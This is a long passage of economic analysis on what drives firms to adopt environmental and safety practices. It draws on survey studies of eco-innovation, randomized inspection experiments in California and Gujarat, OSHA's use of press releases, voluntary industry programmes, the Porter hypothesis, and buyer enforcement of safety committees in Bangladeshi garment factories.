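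How much climate change affected a firm's business was at least as strong an influence, though it is outside the three main drivers. Horbach and Rammer scored this for each firm from 0 to 15. A firm with a score of 8 was about 5 percentage points more likely to have a significant energy-saving product than a similar firm with a score of 5. The score had a positive effect on all eleven types.

### Why policy looks weak in one German study

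Leitner (2018), in *Eco-Innovation*, used the German panel for 2012 to 2014 to examine whether firms had an eco-innovation with a high environmental impact and concluded, as mentioned earlier, that public policy was of limited importance. A driver counted if the firm rated its relevance as high or medium. The table shows the marginal effects for 1,442 firms, and an asterisk marks effects that differ from zero at the 5% level.

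| Driver | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Present or expected demand | +16.3* |
| Voluntary actions or standards | +12.6* |
| Rising costs of energy or other resources | +11.4* |
| Public financial support | +10.2* |
| Reputation | +6.5 |
| Expected regulations or taxes | +5.0 |
| Existing regulations | +3.4 |
| Existing taxes or fees | −1.6 |

This seems to conflict with the later German ratings, in which existing regulation came first. Leitner's explanation is that Germany introduced no major environmental rules after 2010, so firms had little reason to adjust again. That is plausible, and it suggests that any survey covering only recent innovations can miss the effect of older rules. A rule from 2005 might still be the only reason a factory runs its filters in 2014, but the factory would have no new filter to report.

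The conflict is also smaller than it looks. Leitner's estimate for existing regulation has a standard error of almost 4 points, so it is compatible with any effect between about −4 and +11 points. Horbach and Rammer found effects mostly between 3 and 5 points, well inside this range. With almost five times as many observations, they could detect effects that Leitner's sample was too small to distinguish from zero. The studies measure different outcomes, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no good reason to think that regulation had become several times more important by 2024.

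The results may also depend on which outcome a survey measures. If firms stop making changes once they meet a rule's limit, regulation will lead to many changes with a modest impact and few with a high one. Firms would then name regulation often, but naming it would be only a weak predictor of high impact.

Demand shows the opposite pattern. Few firms name it in the later ratings, but it has a large effect in Leitner's model. It looks even more important when managers are asked about obstacles. Leitner cites a 2011 survey of about 5,000 managers of small and medium-sized firms in the European Union, in which almost 70% called uncertain demand a very or somewhat serious problem for eco-innovation. This is compatible with the 8% of German adopters who called demand highly important in 2024, because if few customers ask for cleaner products, the lack of demand will often deter firms and few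 adopters will be responding to demand.

Leitner describes investment in research as a key driver. In Germany, doubling research spending per employee is associated with a probability of high-impact eco-innovation about 4 percentage points higher. In a larger sample of 33,349 firms from 18 European countries, it is associated with a probability of any eco-innovation about 14 points higher. For the larger sample, Leitner reports an effect of 21 points for a 1% rise in spending, but this misreads the coefficient. Spending enters the model as a logarithm, so a 1% rise corresponds to about 0.2 points.

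The European estimate also comes from a model without regulation or customer demand, because the standard European data lacked the questions about motives that the German panel included. When D'Attoma and Pacei (2023) compared manufacturers in Germany, Romania and Portugal in *Firms' eco-innovativeness and its determinants*, they found neither a question about demand nor a usable substitute for one in the European data for 2014. Many cross-country studies therefore can't compare the three main drivers, and their estimates for research may include the effect of demanding customers.

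### Starting, spending and the kind of equipment

Among British firms, Kesidou and Demirel linked demand to the decision to adopt and stricter regulation to the amount spent. According to Leitner's summary of their results, the strictness of regulation made little difference to whether a firm started. One might expect almost the reverse, since a legal requirement ought above all to make reluctant firms start.

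Kesidou and Demirel also used quantile regression, which estimates a factor's effect separately for low, moderate and high spenders. Regulation raised spending among the firms that invested least and most, but not among those in between. The lowest spenders may have been buying just enough to comply, and the highest may have been heavy polluters with a lot at stake. But these are guesses, since the pattern would look the same if, for example, inspectors concentrated on the largest plants and the worst laggards.

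In an earlier paper, the same researchers divided what firms spend money on into three kinds of practice. Demirel and Kesidou (2011), in *Stimulating different types of eco-innovation in the UK*, used a survey by the British environment ministry and found a different set of drivers for each:

- **End-of-pipe equipment**, such as a filter on a chimney, treats pollution after it has formed. Firms bought it mainly when upgrading equipment to improve efficiency, and regulation also had an effect.
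- **Cleaner production technology** changes the process so that less pollution forms. Equipment upgrades were again the main motive, but regulation had no clear effect.
- **Environmental research** responded to regulation and to the prospect of cost savings.

A filter usually saves a factory nothing, so firms that bought filters to become more efficient were perhaps replacing the plant anyway and fitted the filters then, when the extra work was cheapest. If so, many factories would respond to a new rule only several years later, and a survey covering three years could miss the rule's effect.

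The result for environmental research also makes the drivers harder to rank. If regulation leads firms to do research and that research leads to cleaner processes, a model that includes both drivers underestimates regulation's contribution.

Policies on corporate social responsibility had no significant effect on any of the three practices, although Kesidou and Demirel later found that society's expectations did influence whether firms started. The difference may arise because the earlier paper used a Tobit model, in which a single score determines both whether a firm spends anything and how much. Suppose public pressure leads many firms to spend £5,000 each and no more. A selection model can show a strong effect on starting and none on the amount, but a Tobit model combines the two, so the small sums can hide the effect on starting.

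### Drivers by type of practice

The German survey of 2009 was the first to ask separately about different kinds of environmental benefit. Horbach, Rammer and Rennings (2011), in *Determinants of eco-innovations by type of environmental impact*, used it to test whether each kind had its own drivers. Current and expected regulation were particularly important for cutting emissions to air and water, reducing noise, avoiding hazardous substances and making products easier to recycle. Cost savings mattered most for using less energy and material. Customer requirements were important for cleaner products and for several kinds of process change, including those that reduced waste or the use of hazardous substances.

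Regulation had the most influence where firms typically add end-of-pipe equipment, for example to reduce emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Horbach and colleagues found it important in every area except processes that save energy or material.

One explanation is that firms need less regulation to adopt practices that save them money than practices that only spare other people harm. In the decision rule, a higher penalty P changes nothing if the savings S already exceed the cost C. If S is close to zero, the firm needs a penalty or a paying customer to justify adoption. If this explanation is right, costs should be a stronger driver, and regulation a weaker one, for practices that pay for themselves.

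The newest German data allow a test, because Horbach and Rammer classified the eleven types by how much return they usually bring the firm. The table shows this classification alongside the marginal effects of four drivers, in percentage points. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

| Type of practice | Return to the firm | Existing regulation | Energy or material costs | Demand for eco-friendly products | Firm does research |
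|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process: less energy | High | +4.2* | +11.9* | +0.5 | +3.2* |
| Process: less material | High | +3.8* | +5.0* | +1.1 | +3.4* |
| Process: less carbon dioxide | High | +3.6* | +5.5* | +1.9 | +4.3* |
| Process: renewables for fossil energy | Medium | −1.0 | +6.3* | +1.5 | +3.4* |
| Process: recycling | Medium | +3.2* | +5.8* | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| Process: fewer other emissions | Low | +3.1* | +2.4* | +2.4 | +3.4* |
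| Process: replacing dangerous substances | Low | +4.5* | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.1* |
| Product: less energy or carbon dioxide | High | +5.3* | +7.8* | +9.6* | +5.6* |
| Product: easier to recycle | High | +2.2* | +4.4* | +6.1* | +2.3* |
| Product: fewer other emissions | Medium | +5.0* | +2.4* | +8.5* | +3.6* |
| Product: longer life | Medium | +3.5* | +4.2* | +3.2* | +5.0* |

The prediction about costs holds. Among processes, costs have an average effect of 7.5 points on the three types with a high return and 1.7 points on the two with a low return. The prediction about regulation does not hold in this simple form, because regulation has almost the same average effect on the high-return types (3.9 points) as on the low-return ones (3.8 points).

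Percentage points may be misleading here because some practices are much rarer than others. Across the three surveys from 2020 to 2024, 3.1% of firms had made a significant change to replace dangerous substances, compared with 8.9% for saving energy. Relative to how common each practice is, regulation's effect on replacing dangerous substances is about three times its effect on saving energy. But for other emissions, the second low-return type, the proportional effect is only slightly larger than for saving energy and smaller than for saving material. Only one type of practice, replacing dangerous substances, therefore supports the prediction.

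Leitner's data for 2014 fit the explanation better. Expected regulation had an effect of 6.4 points on lower carbon dioxide emissions and 5.8 on the switch to renewables, but only 1.3 on saving energy and 0.1 on saving material. Rising costs had their largest effects on processes and products that save energy. The estimated effects of regulation already in force, however, were too close together to tell apart, at 1.8 points for saving energy and 2.8 for replacing dangerous substances.

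In the newest data, regulation is associated with saving energy, even though firms would have reason to save energy anyway if it pays for itself. Firms may have overlooked the savings until a rule drew their attention to them, as Porter and van der Linde argued. Leitner describes earlier work by Rexhäuser and Rammer that is consistent with this. They found that resource-saving innovations raised profits even when regulation had prompted them, whereas regulation-driven innovations that only reduced harm to others lowered profits. Horbach and colleagues found that environmental management systems, which make a firm track its use of energy and materials, were especially important for cost-saving technology. They suggest that such systems help because firms lack information about their own processes.

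Horbach and Rammer expected subsidies to matter most where returns to the firm are low, or where neither regulation nor taxation gives it a reason to act. Subsidies had significant effects on energy-saving processes (8.9 points), renewables (8.2), energy-saving products (7.5) and lower carbon dioxide emissions (6.2), and on no other type. Three of these four bring the firm a high return, so the result probably reflects what governments choose to pay for, which in Germany is largely climate policy. Only renewables clearly fit the expectation. They attribute regulation's lack of effect on renewables to weak tax incentives and regulatory pressure in Germany at the time.

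Replacing dangerous substances is the practice in the table closest to workplace and product safety, and its drivers are unusual. Neither costs nor demand for eco-friendly products had a detectable effect. Public procurement requirements had the largest effect (6.4 points), followed by existing regulation (4.5) and reputation (3.8). Firms seem to replace a dangerous substance mainly when a government requires it, either as regulator or as customer. A survey that counted only private buyers as customers would miss the effect of procurement requirements.

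## Regulation as a driver

Firms often name regulation in questionnaires as a reason for adopting safety practices, but their answers can't show what they would have done without it. Experiments come closer to showing this. If an agency picks factories to inspect at random, researchers can compare them with similar factories that it did not pick. A firm may respond to the rule itself, to the risk of an inspection and a fine, to the prospect of bad publicity, or to a stricter rule that it expects. Experiments can also separate these influences, which questionnaires group together.

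### The deterrence condition

Leaving customers and savings aside, the decision rule from the first section shortens to

p × F > C

where p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation and F is the penalty.

For most American workplaces, p is tiny. According to Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, for 8 million workplaces. If they had spread these evenly, each workplace could have expected a visit about once every 107 years. With a fine of $40,000, the expected penalty would be

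(75,000 / 8,000,000) × $40,000 = $375 a year

At this fine and chance of inspection, a guard that costs $1,000 a year would not be worth fitting. That would change only if the fine exceeded about $107,000 or the chance of an inspection exceeded 2.5% a year.

Inspectors concentrate on dangerous industries and on sites with complaints or accidents, so a shop with open presses runs a higher risk than this. But many firms also comply with rules that nobody is likely to check. Some managers obey a rule because it is the law. A rule can also specify what counts as an adequate guard, so the owner doesn't have to work it out. And if the manufacturer builds the required guard into every press, the buyer complies without deciding to.

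The effects of a rule itself are the hardest to measure, because a rule usually applies to every firm at once. In *What Triggers Environmental Management and Innovation?*, Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2008) found that environmental innovation in German manufacturing was associated mainly with how strict firms thought environmental policy was. They warn that this is a correlation based on respondents' perceptions.

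### Inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful, because inspectors often visit places that have just had an accident. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit would make inspections look more effective than they are, since injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 single-site firms chosen this way with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. It matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, using the closest in size when there were several candidates.

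"Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that OSHA requires, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. The logs can be misleading. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

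Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the control group. The published confidence intervals match these estimates only if they are in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspections had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, sales or survival, although the estimate for sales was compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

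The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate. This is more accurate than Levine's description of the study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they built a control group by matching. That group might include firms that the agency had selected but inspectors had skipped. However, the inspected firms and the control group had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

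A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), also supports the result. It used a federal programme in which OSHA had allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9%. These workplaces were unusually dangerous, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* (Arnold Ventures).

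Fear of another fine may explain only part of the improvement. Levine notes that an inspector may also get a specific hazard fixed, give the employer information or make managers more alert to safety. The California study cannot separate these effects. It also does not measure improvements that firms made because they feared an inspection that never came.

Random inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. According to J-PAL's summary, 481 plants received an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, an average of about three a year. The other 479 continued under the regulator's usual practice. The treatment more than doubled inspections but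 increased compliance only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the extra random inspections to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator assigned led to three times as much abatement as the same number of random ones.

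Targeting may not be the only reason for the difference from California. Injuries cost employers money through insurance and lost work, so an inspector's warning can be useful even without a fine. Cleaner waste water, however, usually saves a factory no money. Penalties may also have been too rare. *Inspections and emissions in India* (1997), a World Bank working paper based on an earlier sample of Indian plants, found that formal inspections did not seem to reduce emissions, possibly because enforcement was unlikely and penalties were low.

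The deterrence condition therefore needs another term:

p × q × F > C

where q is the chance that the regulator punishes a violation it has detected. If q is close to zero, doubling the number of inspections achieves little. American research that Johnson summarises points the same way. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an environmental inspection that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

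### Publicity

In China, detecting violations by the largest polluters is nearly automatic. Monitors at 24,620 plants record emissions every hour, and both regulators and the public can see the data. More than a third of these plants still violated pollution standards in 2019. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of complaints. For eight months, volunteers complained when plants in randomly chosen groups broke the limits, either privately to the regulator or the firm, or publicly on the social media platform Weibo.

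Public appeals to the regulator reduced violations by more than 60% and private ones by about 25%, although the wording was almost the same. The appeals contained no new information about emissions, so violations probably fell because the regulator became more likely to act on them. To test this, the researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. This raised the chance of an on-site investigation by nearly 65%.

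There was no sign that pollution had shifted to plants without appeals, as it might have if regulators had moved their attention away from them. The researchers included 95% of the monitored plants in some cities and 70% in others, and plants without appeals did no worse in the cities with more appeals. But Chinese local officials have strong reasons to avoid public unrest, and regulators elsewhere might find it easier to ignore an appeal with ten likes.

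In 2009, OSHA in the United States began systematically issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff in a regression discontinuity design to study how publicity affected other workplaces. A site fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is far more likely to publicise its violations. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so firms had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it.

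The 2017 draft reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations (a 73% fall) at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell, which suggests that the workplaces really had become safer.

Johnson's best-known estimate is that one press release achieved as much as 210 inspections, up from 40 or more in the draft. The estimate depends heavily on how many other workplaces are counted, and Johnson told the magazine *Safety+Health* that it rested on some assumptions, including about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles. The finding that publicity affects neighbouring firms is therefore more certain than the number of inspections that one press release matches.

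The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson concludes that employers feared costly reactions from their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If employers had mainly feared an inspection, one would expect some improvement where unions were weak too. However, union strength was not randomly assigned, so some of its apparent effect could come from other differences between areas. Johnson's 2022 lecture slides also report larger effects where local newspapers were strong.

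### Rules that firms expect

A firm may also adopt a practice before any rule requires it. Suppose a company is building a factory and can install a filter now for €100,000 or add one in five years for €180,000. If it sees a 50% chance that a law will require the filter by then, waiting has an expected cost of €90,000, so it waits. At 60%, the expected cost rises to €108,000, so it installs the filter now. Interest and running costs would raise the probability needed to justify acting early.

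A company may also wait because the details of a law are uncertain, and a filter it buys today may not meet the final standard. A law can even penalise early action if it requires every factory to cut emissions by the same percentage from its current level, because a factory that has already made the easy cuts has only the expensive ones left.

There is little evidence on how strongly expected rules drive adoption. The German survey models in the previous section showed no separate effect of expected rules once existing rules were included. Experiments are difficult because researchers can't easily make some firms expect a law and others not. Managers in Johnson's study did respond to a threat that had not yet reached them, but the threat was enforcement of existing rules.

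### Voluntary programmes

An industry can also respond to a possible law by promising to improve without one. Suppose 50 firms face a 40% chance of a law that would cost each of them €500,000. A voluntary code would cost each firm €100,000 and reduce the chance of the law to 10%. This lowers each firm's expected cost from the law by €150,000, so the code is worthwhile if everyone follows it. But if one firm signs and does nothing, the chance of the law might rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. The firm would save €100,000 and add only €3,000 to its expected cost from the law. Without audits or sanctions, every firm has a reason to sign the code and ignore it.

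This problem seems to have affected Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry launched after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 damaged its reputation. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme when it neither punished members that fell short nor required outside audits. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), they found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. This does not prove that joining slowed them down, because heavy polluters may have had both the most to gain from a better reputation and the most difficulty improving.

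In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Releases reached the 50% target a year early, but some of the reduction came before the programme began, and companies that never joined contributed to it too. The law already required companies to phase out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Researchers have tried to correct for which companies chose to join, but they disagree about whether the programme itself reduced releases.

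Selection can make a programme appear to reduce injuries even when it has no effect, as Levine showed with an example about OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. OSHA reports that members of these programmes have injury rates far below their industry's average, but firms must have a below-average rate to join and stay. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates start using the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. After two years, some firms will have lower rates by chance, and only those can join. A researcher who looks only at the members will see average rates before they began and lower rates afterwards. To avoid this error, the researcher would have to follow all 100 firms, including those that failed to qualify.

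### The Porter hypothesis

So far, compliance has appeared mainly as a cost. Porter and van der Linde's argument that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that pay for themselves, at least in part, became known as the Porter hypothesis. Researchers now usually distinguish three versions, which *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) sets out:

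- **The weak version** holds that environmental policy stimulates new products and processes.
- **The narrow version** holds that market-based policies, such as charges on emissions, do this particularly well.
- **The strong version** holds that the resulting innovations can make firms, and even countries, more competitive.

Suppose a rule costs a factory €100,000, and its engineers develop a process that saves €40,000 while complying. This supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts innovation, but not the strong version, that the innovation more than offsets the cost of complying. The factory is still €60,000 worse off. To support the strong version, the innovation would have to bring in more than €100,000 through savings or new sales. New sales are plausible if the rule creates a market for cleaner products and the first firms to develop them lead that market.

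The weak version has considerable support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. It also found that flexible regulation could encourage innovation, which supports the narrow version. The 2008 German study is a partial exception, because it linked innovation to the strictness of policy but not to any single policy instrument.

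However, the weak version is a modest claim. A firm that has to reduce its emissions will look for cheaper ways to do so, even if it had never overlooked a profitable improvement. Its engineers may also drop more valuable work to do this, and a study that counts only green innovations would miss that loss.

The strong version is more controversial, and tests of it have produced conflicting results. Most estimates of regulation's effect on productivity or competitiveness are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Positive estimates are more common for regions and countries than for individual firms and plants, possibly because strict rules force the least efficient plants to close and better ones take over their business, which raises the average without helping the firms that closed. *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed 84 highly cited papers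 and found that researchers had tested the weak version most often.

The California inspections provide some indirect evidence from workplace safety. Levine estimates that an inspection saved $32,829 in workers' compensation costs over five years. He raises this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by adding indirect costs such as lost production, based on an insurer's survey of executives. If the larger figures are right, many owners had been overlooking safety improvements that would have paid for themselves. But part of the savings went to insurers, and Levine did not measure what the firms spent on safety. The results make it unlikely that the inspections ruined employers, but they do not show that employers profited.

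### Filters instead of new processes

Whether a rule leads to savings depends partly on whether firms comply with end-of-pipe equipment or with cleaner production technology. Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2007), in *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production Measures?*, used an OECD survey of facilities in seven countries to examine which factors favoured each. Regulation was associated mainly with end-of-pipe equipment, while cost savings and management systems tended to favour cleaner production.

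However, about 77% of the facilities said they invested mainly in cleaner production rather than in add-ons such as filters. *Survey among Seven OECD Countries*, ZEW's summary of the survey, gives a range from 57.5% in Germany to 86.5% in Japan. The survey's finding on regulation is about the direction in which it pushes firms, and like other survey results, it relies on the firms' own reports.

An emission limit can lead a firm to choose a filter over a new process that would cut emissions further. In an invented example, a factory emits 80 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a new rule limits it to 50. A filter would remove 30 tonnes and cost €40,000 a year. A new process would remove 60 tonnes and cost €100,000 a year, but save €30,000 in materials, for a net cost of €70,000. The factory buys the filter because it is cheaper and there is no reward under the rule for cutting emissions below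 50 tonnes.

Now suppose the government replaces the limit with a charge of €1,500 per tonne.

| Choice | Annual net cost of equipment | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Filter | €40,000 | €75,000 | €115,000 |
| New process | €70,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 |

A charge on emissions can make a cleaner process the cheapest choice for a factory. Frondel and colleagues suggest that charges for waste and energy use could encourage cleaner production. A charge would not help if the regulator couldn't measure the emissions, whereas an inspector can easily see whether a factory has a filter. Short deadlines also favour filters, because a factory can usually add one faster than it can redesign its process.

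### Where regulation fails

The factory that bought the filter has no reason to do more unless the limit becomes stricter. Such minimal compliance may also partly explain why public appeals in China reduced violations by more than 60% but average sulphur dioxide concentrations by only 12.2%. A plant slightly above the limit could end its violation with a small cut, and plants that already complied had little reason to change.

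Limits also become outdated as knowledge advances. Most of OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from shortly after Congress created the agency in 1970, and OSHA itself considers many of them inadequate. A factory can comply with such a limit and still expose workers to levels that doctors now regard as harmful. A rule that requires a particular technology rather than a result can discourage firms from developing a better one, because they must persuade the regulator to allow it before they can use it.

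Regulators also usually know less than the firms they oversee. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it thought were dirtiest, but had poor information about pollution. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions, according to their model. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit, and that it could have done nearly as well by choosing those with the most predicted injuries.

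Some regulators rely on private auditors, which can create a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo and colleagues, describes markets in which firms choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports high emissions may lose the client to one who reports low emissions, leaving the regulator with reassuring figures from the factories it most needs to inspect.

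## Customer demand as a driver

Customers can punish an unsafe supplier by buying from someone else, without inspectors or courts. In the decision rule, this threat raises R, the extra revenue from a safety practice. The threat works well only if the buyer bears the harm, can observe how safe the product or the factory is, and can switch to another supplier.

### When demand rewards safety

Suppose a cut-off switch adds €10 to the cost of an electric heater and prevents an average of €15 in fire losses over the heater's life. If the buyer would bear the whole loss, can see the switch and can choose between makers, heaters with the switch will sell for up to €15 more. A maker that leaves it out will lose customers.

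Now suppose the buyer lives in a block of flats and €9 of the expected loss would fall on the neighbours. The switch is then worth only €6 to the buyer, so no maker fits it.

Hiding the switch inside the casing has a similar effect. If one heater in five has a switch and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most €3 extra for the chance of getting one. A maker that fits the switch loses €7 on every heater and soon stops fitting it, and buyers then have no reason to pay anything extra. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of process in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

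Customers' ability to switch suppliers matters most after the first purchase. A factory whose presses accept only one maker's replacement guards has to keep buying them even if the maker starts using thinner steel. But demand can have some effect without competition, because even a monopolist can profit from a safer heater if customers will pay €15 more for it.

Certificates and audits help customers who can't check safety themselves. A shopper can't inspect a wiring diagram or a factory in another country, but can look for a label from someone who has. This helps only if the inspector is honest and checks the right things. It also doesn't protect people living near the factory unless buyers care about their safety.

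How well the conditions hold depends on the customer. Consumers are often the people harmed by a dangerous product, but they know little about it. A business customer can send auditors, write safety requirements into a contract and threaten to withdraw a large order. But it may care about a supplier's workers only as far as its own customers, courts or investors make it.

Public purchasers can pay for benefits to third parties because they spend public money. They also buy on a large scale. The European Commission's *The Potential of Market Pull Instruments for Promoting Innovation in Environmental Characteristics* (2009), written by consultants, puts public purchasing at about 16% of the EU's gross domestic product and says this is probably enough to push suppliers towards greener products. However, an official who has to accept the lowest bid can't use that power.

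### Products that benefit the buyer

If buyers pay mainly for their own benefit, cleaner products should spread fastest when they also save the customer money or trouble. Kammerer tested this in *The effects of customer benefit and regulation on environmental product innovation* (2009), a study of German makers of electrical and electronic appliances. The study looked separately at energy efficiency, toxic substances, material use and electromagnetic fields, because an appliance can benefit its owner in one of these respects and not in another. A more efficient refrigerator lowers the owner's electricity bill, while one made with less material may not help the owner.

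Kammerer used a logit model, which is similar to a probit model. Customer benefit and regulation were both associated with a higher likelihood of introducing environmental improvements, with applying them more broadly and with more novel improvements. The British study described earlier linked demand only to the decision to start. Kammerer's results are associations within one industry, and the influence could also run the other way, because a firm that has developed a cleaner appliance has good reason to look for ways it benefits customers.

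The newer German survey fits this theory only partly. Demand had a smaller effect on longer-lasting products than on the other three types of product innovation, even though a longer life benefits the owner. One likely reason is that shoppers can't tell how long a washing machine will last.

An experiment by Jacobs supports this explanation. A representative sample of 499 German consumers chose between household appliances, some with a label stating the product's lifetime. The label made people more likely to choose a product, though with diminishing effect, and it weakened the influence of established brands compared with new ones. Shoppers may have been using the brand as a rough guide to durability until the label gave them a better one. A favourable attitude to long-lasting appliances affected preferences only when it was based on personal gain rather than environmental benefit.

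People sound more generous in surveys, where saying they would pay more doesn't commit them to doing so. Doran and Ryan (2014), in *The Importance of the Diverse Drivers and Types of Environmental Innovation*, cite a survey in which 86% of customers were willing to pay more for household products that did less harm to the environment. The studies of firms they review found that demand had significant effects in Germany and Flanders but little effect in Spain. They also report that pressure to eco-innovate is strongest in markets close to the final consumer, where firms can explain what the customer gains.

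Demand for a safety technology can change over time and be hard to separate from the effects of regulation, as happened with airbags. Airbags protect the people in the car, so the buyer's household receives much of the benefit. General Motors offered them as an option on some American models in the mid-1970s, but sold only about 10,000 cars with them and dropped the option. This suggests that few buyers were willing to pay the price, although many had probably never heard of airbags and dealers had little reason to promote them.

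In 1984, the American government required new cars to have restraints that work without any action by the occupant, phased in from the 1987 to the 1990 model years. Manufacturers could comply with either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. Many drivers disliked the automatic belts, and manufacturers increasingly chose airbags and advertised them. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, but most new cars had them well before that.

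Customer demand may help explain why airbags spread before the mandate required them, but customers probably had more influence on which device manufacturers chose than on whether they installed one. The earlier rule had already forced manufacturers to install some device, which made the extra cost of an airbag smaller than it had been in the 1970s. Manufacturers also knew from 1991 that the airbag mandate was coming. Once airbags were standard equipment, their price was included in the price of the car, so sales could no longer be used to estimate what buyers would have paid for them.

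### Buyers who enforce the law

Blocked exits in a garment factory endanger its workers but don't make the shirts any less comfortable for the people who buy them. The first condition for demand to work therefore fails almost completely in the garment trade, unless retailers suffer for conditions at their suppliers. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers, and Western retailers came under intense pressure to act.

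In July 2013, Bangladesh changed its labour law to require factories with 50 or more workers to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, then did little to enforce them. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American retailers and clothing companies, decided to enforce the requirement on its members' suppliers.

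*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) describes an experiment in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau persuaded the Alliance to choose at random which factories joined its programme first. In each of 41 factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved an action plan and then checked for six months that the committee was carrying it out. The other 43 joined after the study. The Alliance helped to pay for the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

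Researchers visited each factory three times in about ten months, and 80 factories stayed in the study. The table shows results from the second visit, when the treated factories had been in the programme for three to four months. The indexes are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much factories differ from each other.

| Outcome | Effect of buyer enforcement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law (index) | +0.22 |
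| Physical safety and awareness of safety (index) | +0.16 |
| Workers' job satisfaction and well-being (index) | −0.14 |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | about 15% lower |
| Wages and employment | no detectable change |

The rise in compliance came mostly from committees doing more of what the law required. At the second visit, 56% of committees in treated factories had carried out at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% in control factories. Workers in treated factories were also somewhat more likely to have guards on their machines and to wear protective equipment.

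The effect on injuries is less certain. Clinic records were available for only 62 factories, and the fall in visits could be due to chance. Injuries in the official registers rose by 25%, but the rise came from minor injuries and was also statistically insignificant. Boudreau had expected that stronger committees might encourage workers to report more accidents, so she treated the physical checks as the better measure.

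Most of the improvement came from better-managed factories. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in factories whose managers met frequently with workers about production, and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the rest. Job satisfaction fell mostly in the poorly managed factories. In terms of the decision rule, those factories faced much the same threat of losing orders but had a higher C, because their managers did not know how to run a committee that workers would trust.

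Several months after the intensive checks ended, the compliance gap was still about 0.22. The safety gap had halved to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the control factories had improved too. Those factories also supplied Alliance members and remained under its ordinary monitoring. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of additional enforcement, so the buyers' total influence was probably larger.

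A factory that failed to comply could lose the business of all 29 Alliance companies, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its life, from a supplier base of 600 to 700. In a study of Gap's suppliers that Boudreau summarises, Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) likewise found that a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with the threat of fewer orders. But Alliance members do not seem to have paid more for safer production. Among the 53 factories that exported directly, the programme had no detectable effect on prices.

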